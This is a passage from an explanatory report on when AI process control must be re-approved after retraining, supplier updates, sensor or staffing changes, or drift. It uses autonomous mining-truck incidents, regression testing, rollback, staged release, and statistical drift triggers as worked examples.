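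*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver. The mine had released a new turning loop in the trucks' control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or told drivers about it. The truck turned across the cart's path at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries. The regulator listed inadequate change management among the causes.

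Two other incidents followed a loss of communications. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that stopped, as designed, when a network trailer failed. When operators tried to board the trucks to recover them, the trucks drove forward. WorkSafe WA recommended defining safe states in which people may approach a truck, and making those states recognisable in the field.

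The other incident happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, an excavator operator had left the cab during an outage and was on the way back when communications returned. A driverless truck then reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the chief inspector said no equipment was defective. The inspectorate asked mines to review how they restart after outages.

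Weather can also create conditions that a truck cannot handle. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that on 16 March 2019 two driverless trucks lost traction after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine and collided at about 14 and 27 km/h. Fully Loaded, a trucking news site, quoted the state regulator as saying it was critical that operators verify local conditions.

In these cases the danger came from a new route, a restart or a wet road, and no investigator blamed a change to the trucks' driving software. A company that repeats its check only after software updates would have missed all of these dangers. Restarts are also a risk on the columns. If the AI's network fails for an hour, technicians may be working on a column when the network returns, so a person should confirm that the column is clear before switching the AI back on.

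### Changes that reopen the decision

| Change | What could go wrong on the columns | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any steam setting may differ from before | All model tests and a new shadow period |
| Supplier's unannounced update | As for retraining, but nobody at the site knows | As for retraining; conventional controller meanwhile |
| New feedstock | The AI has no experience of how the feed boils | Hazard study, data coverage, simulation, shadow operation on the new feed |
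| Replaced sensor | It reads lower than the old one, so the AI adds steam | Calibration, sensor-fault tests, independence of the safeguards |
| Altered staffing | Nobody on the night shift can run the columns by hand | Off-switch test and operation without the AI on every affected shift |

The company's accident calculation does not count on operators to prevent accidents, so a smaller night crew would not change the calculated frequency, but it could change the answer to the mandatory question about running without the AI. Training can also lapse while crew size stays the same. NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* reports that investigators found workers were inconsistently trained in the latest procedures.

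Adelard also count changes elsewhere in the plant as reasons to reopen the decision. If engineers cannot show that the old training and test data still suit the new conditions, the AI needs an update, which reopens the decision again.

### Why a small correction can have distant effects

A programmer who corrects one rule in conventional software can often show that the other rules still work as before. A trained model has no separate rule for each situation. It calculates every answer from the same set of numbers, called weights. Retraining adjusts these weights to reduce the average error.

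A model with a single adjustable weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose it sets the steam, in tonnes an hour, from the outdoor temperature T:

steam = 9 − 0.02 × (T − 15).

On a 35°C day, the model sets 8.6 tonnes. Engineers find that this is too much for the condenser, so they add more hot-day records and retrain the model. Its temperature weight changes from 0.02 to 0.04, and the hot-day setting falls to 8.2 tonnes, as intended. But the setting for a −5°C day also changes, rising from 9.4 to 9.8 tonnes, even though the cold-day records did not change.

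Anyone can see the side effect in this formula. A neural network, though, may have thousands of weights or more, and changing them can alter the shape of its response to a single input in many places. An engineer can't tell from the weights which other settings have moved. The cold-day tests were valid for the old version, but they don't show how the new one behaves on a cold day.

### Testing, locking and reversing a new version

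Regression tests are a fixed set of cases that every new version has to pass. For the columns, they would include past upsets, simulated cooling failures, faulty sensors and every error found in earlier versions. The team should compare the versions case by case. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails only 6, but the old version handled 4 of those 6, and 2 of those 4 are cooling failures. The team should reject the update even though it fails fewer cases overall.

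Engineers can also run both versions on a year of recorded data and examine the moments when their settings differ most. This may reveal changes that no fixed test covers. Developers must not train on the regression cases, or the new version may pass without having become safer in similar situations.

**Version locking** keeps untested changes from reaching the plant. The control system can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the model file changes, and refuse to load a file with the wrong code. The plant cannot do this for a language model on a supplier's server. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask whether a product can run on site, or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. If it can't, the contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before changing it. Staff can also ask the model the same test questions each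 day, which would expose a large change but could miss a small one.

**Rollback** means returning to an earlier approved version. The plant should keep the old model with its software and settings, and practise restoring it. At Yokkaichi, staff said they could go straight back to the existing model if a new one did not work, or stop the AI and use the ordinary control system. An old version is safe to restore only if it still suits the plant. If a technician has replaced a temperature sensor since that version was last used, the old model may process the new sensor's readings incorrectly, and the ordinary control system is the better choice.

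### Releasing to one place first

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. It changed the program's configuration data, so a company that checked only new program versions would have installed it without a check. The new route for the mine's trucks was also a change to data.

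CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once, and 8.5 million systems crashed. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those systems and stopped the release when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

The company with the columns can likewise run a new version on column 1 for a month before putting it on the other two. This would quickly reveal a fault that appears in ordinary running, such as an oscillating valve. It would probably not reveal a fault that causes one excursion in five column-years, since the chance of seeing that in a month is under 2%. A staged release exposes only one column to such rare faults during that month, but it cannot replace the tests.

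### A numerical trigger for drift

Drift needs its own trigger for repeating the check because nobody decides to make the change. Excursions are too rare to be that trigger. If the AI stays within its excursion budget, the plant may run for months without one, even if the condensers are getting dirty.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give no figures for the thresholds at which a plant should return to conventional control, so each plant has to derive its own from its records. One method they suggest is statistical process control, which separates unusual changes from normal variation.

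For the columns, a simple program can predict the pressure from the feed, the weather and the steam flow, assuming a clean condenser. Engineers then track the measured pressure minus the predicted pressure. They cannot rely on the pressure alone, because the AI may be compensating for the dirt. Suppose the daily average of this difference was 0 during the shadow year, with a standard deviation of 0.02 bar. A common rule is to act when a value is more than three standard deviations from normal:

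daily trigger = 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 bar

weekly trigger = 3 × 0.02 ÷ √7 = 0.023 bar.

The weekly trigger is lower because random variation partly cancels out over seven days. If dirt adds 0.01 bar a month, the drift takes six months to reach the daily trigger but only about ten weeks to reach the weekly one. With three columns, the weekly trigger would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years if the days were independent. Hot spells last several days, so the days are not quite independent, and engineers should test the trigger on old records before relying on it.

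When the weekly average passes 0.023 bar, the AI goes back one stage until someone has found the cause. If the condenser is dirty, cleaning it may be enough. Retraining the AI to cope with the dirt would mean making the whole go/no-go decision again, and a faulty pressure sensor would mean checking the safeguards.

A change in the mix of operating conditions should be a second trigger for repeating the check. Adelard treat this mix as part of the operating environment. If the heaviest feed made up 10% of the training records but makes up 20% of a month's operation, the AI may do worse even though every reading is still in range. Developers can make a model less sensitive to such shifts by training it on a wider range of conditions, but it may then be less accurate in normal operation.

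### The cost of repeating the whole check

After retraining, the excursion record starts again from zero. The budget with the independent limiter is 2 excursions per column-year, so the new version needs 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 column-years without an excursion, or six months of shadow operation on three columns. Adelard expect almost any change to a model's data or training to require complete revalidation. They also say that keeping the safety argument up to date may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates, and that companies should consider this before building a system.

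By contrast, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to update models continuously with new plant data, after validation in simulation. Frequent updates limit drift, but each one could introduce a fault. If 2% of retrained versions had a dangerous fault that the tests missed, a plant that retrained 20 times would have a 33% chance of installing at least one.

Waiting six months costs little on the columns. The old version can keep running while the new one is in shadow operation, and the conventional controller can take over if the old version turns out to be dangerous. The company loses some steam savings but does not have to choose between a faulty AI and an untested one.

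Delaying an update is more dangerous where the AI itself provides protection. Suppose a plant has ten leaks a year, its detector misses 20% of them, and a new version would miss 10%. Taking six months to re-approve the detector would mean missing an extra half a leak on average. The plant can avoid most of these extra misses by running both versions and responding if either gives a warning, but it will get more false alarms. This doesn't work for a controller, because a valve can only take one setting at a time.

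A heavy procedure can also discourage people from reporting faults, since each report may lead to six months of work. The company can reduce this problem by basing the extent of the check on what changed. If a security patch to the computer running the AI leaves the model file identical, the company needs to test timing, connections and fallback, but doesn't need to run a new shadow period.

### Change plans approved in advance

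For changes that a plant expects to repeat, the gate team can approve a plan before anyone makes them. American regulators already accept such plans for medical devices that use AI, under the name "predetermined change control plans". A plan for the columns might allow retraining once a year under these rules:

- The new records come from the same columns, feeds and sensors, and the training method stays the same.
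- The new version passes every regression test that the old one passed.
- It spends a month in shadow operation, then a month on column 1 before the others.
- For its first six months, its setting may exceed the old version's by at most 0.1 tonnes of steam an hour.
- Any failure sends the change to the full gate.

The plan's safety depends mainly on the cap of 0.1 tonnes. A month of shadow operation on three columns is only 0.25 column-years, which supports a bound of 12 excursions per column-year, far above the budget. The plan is defensible only if engineers have shown that an extra 0.1 tonnes can't turn a safe setting into a dangerous one. If they have, the evidence for the old version still applies to the new one while that version builds up its own record. The old version has to keep running alongside the new one so that the two can be compared.

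Small permitted changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the steam by 0.1 tonnes would together raise it one tonne above the level in the version the manager approved. The plan should therefore limit the total change from the approved version as well as the change in each update, and it should expire on a fixed date.

Such a plan can't cover an urgent fix that has to change the AI's behaviour by more than the cap, or a new feed for which nobody has collected data. In those cases, the columns go back to the conventional controller until the full check is complete.
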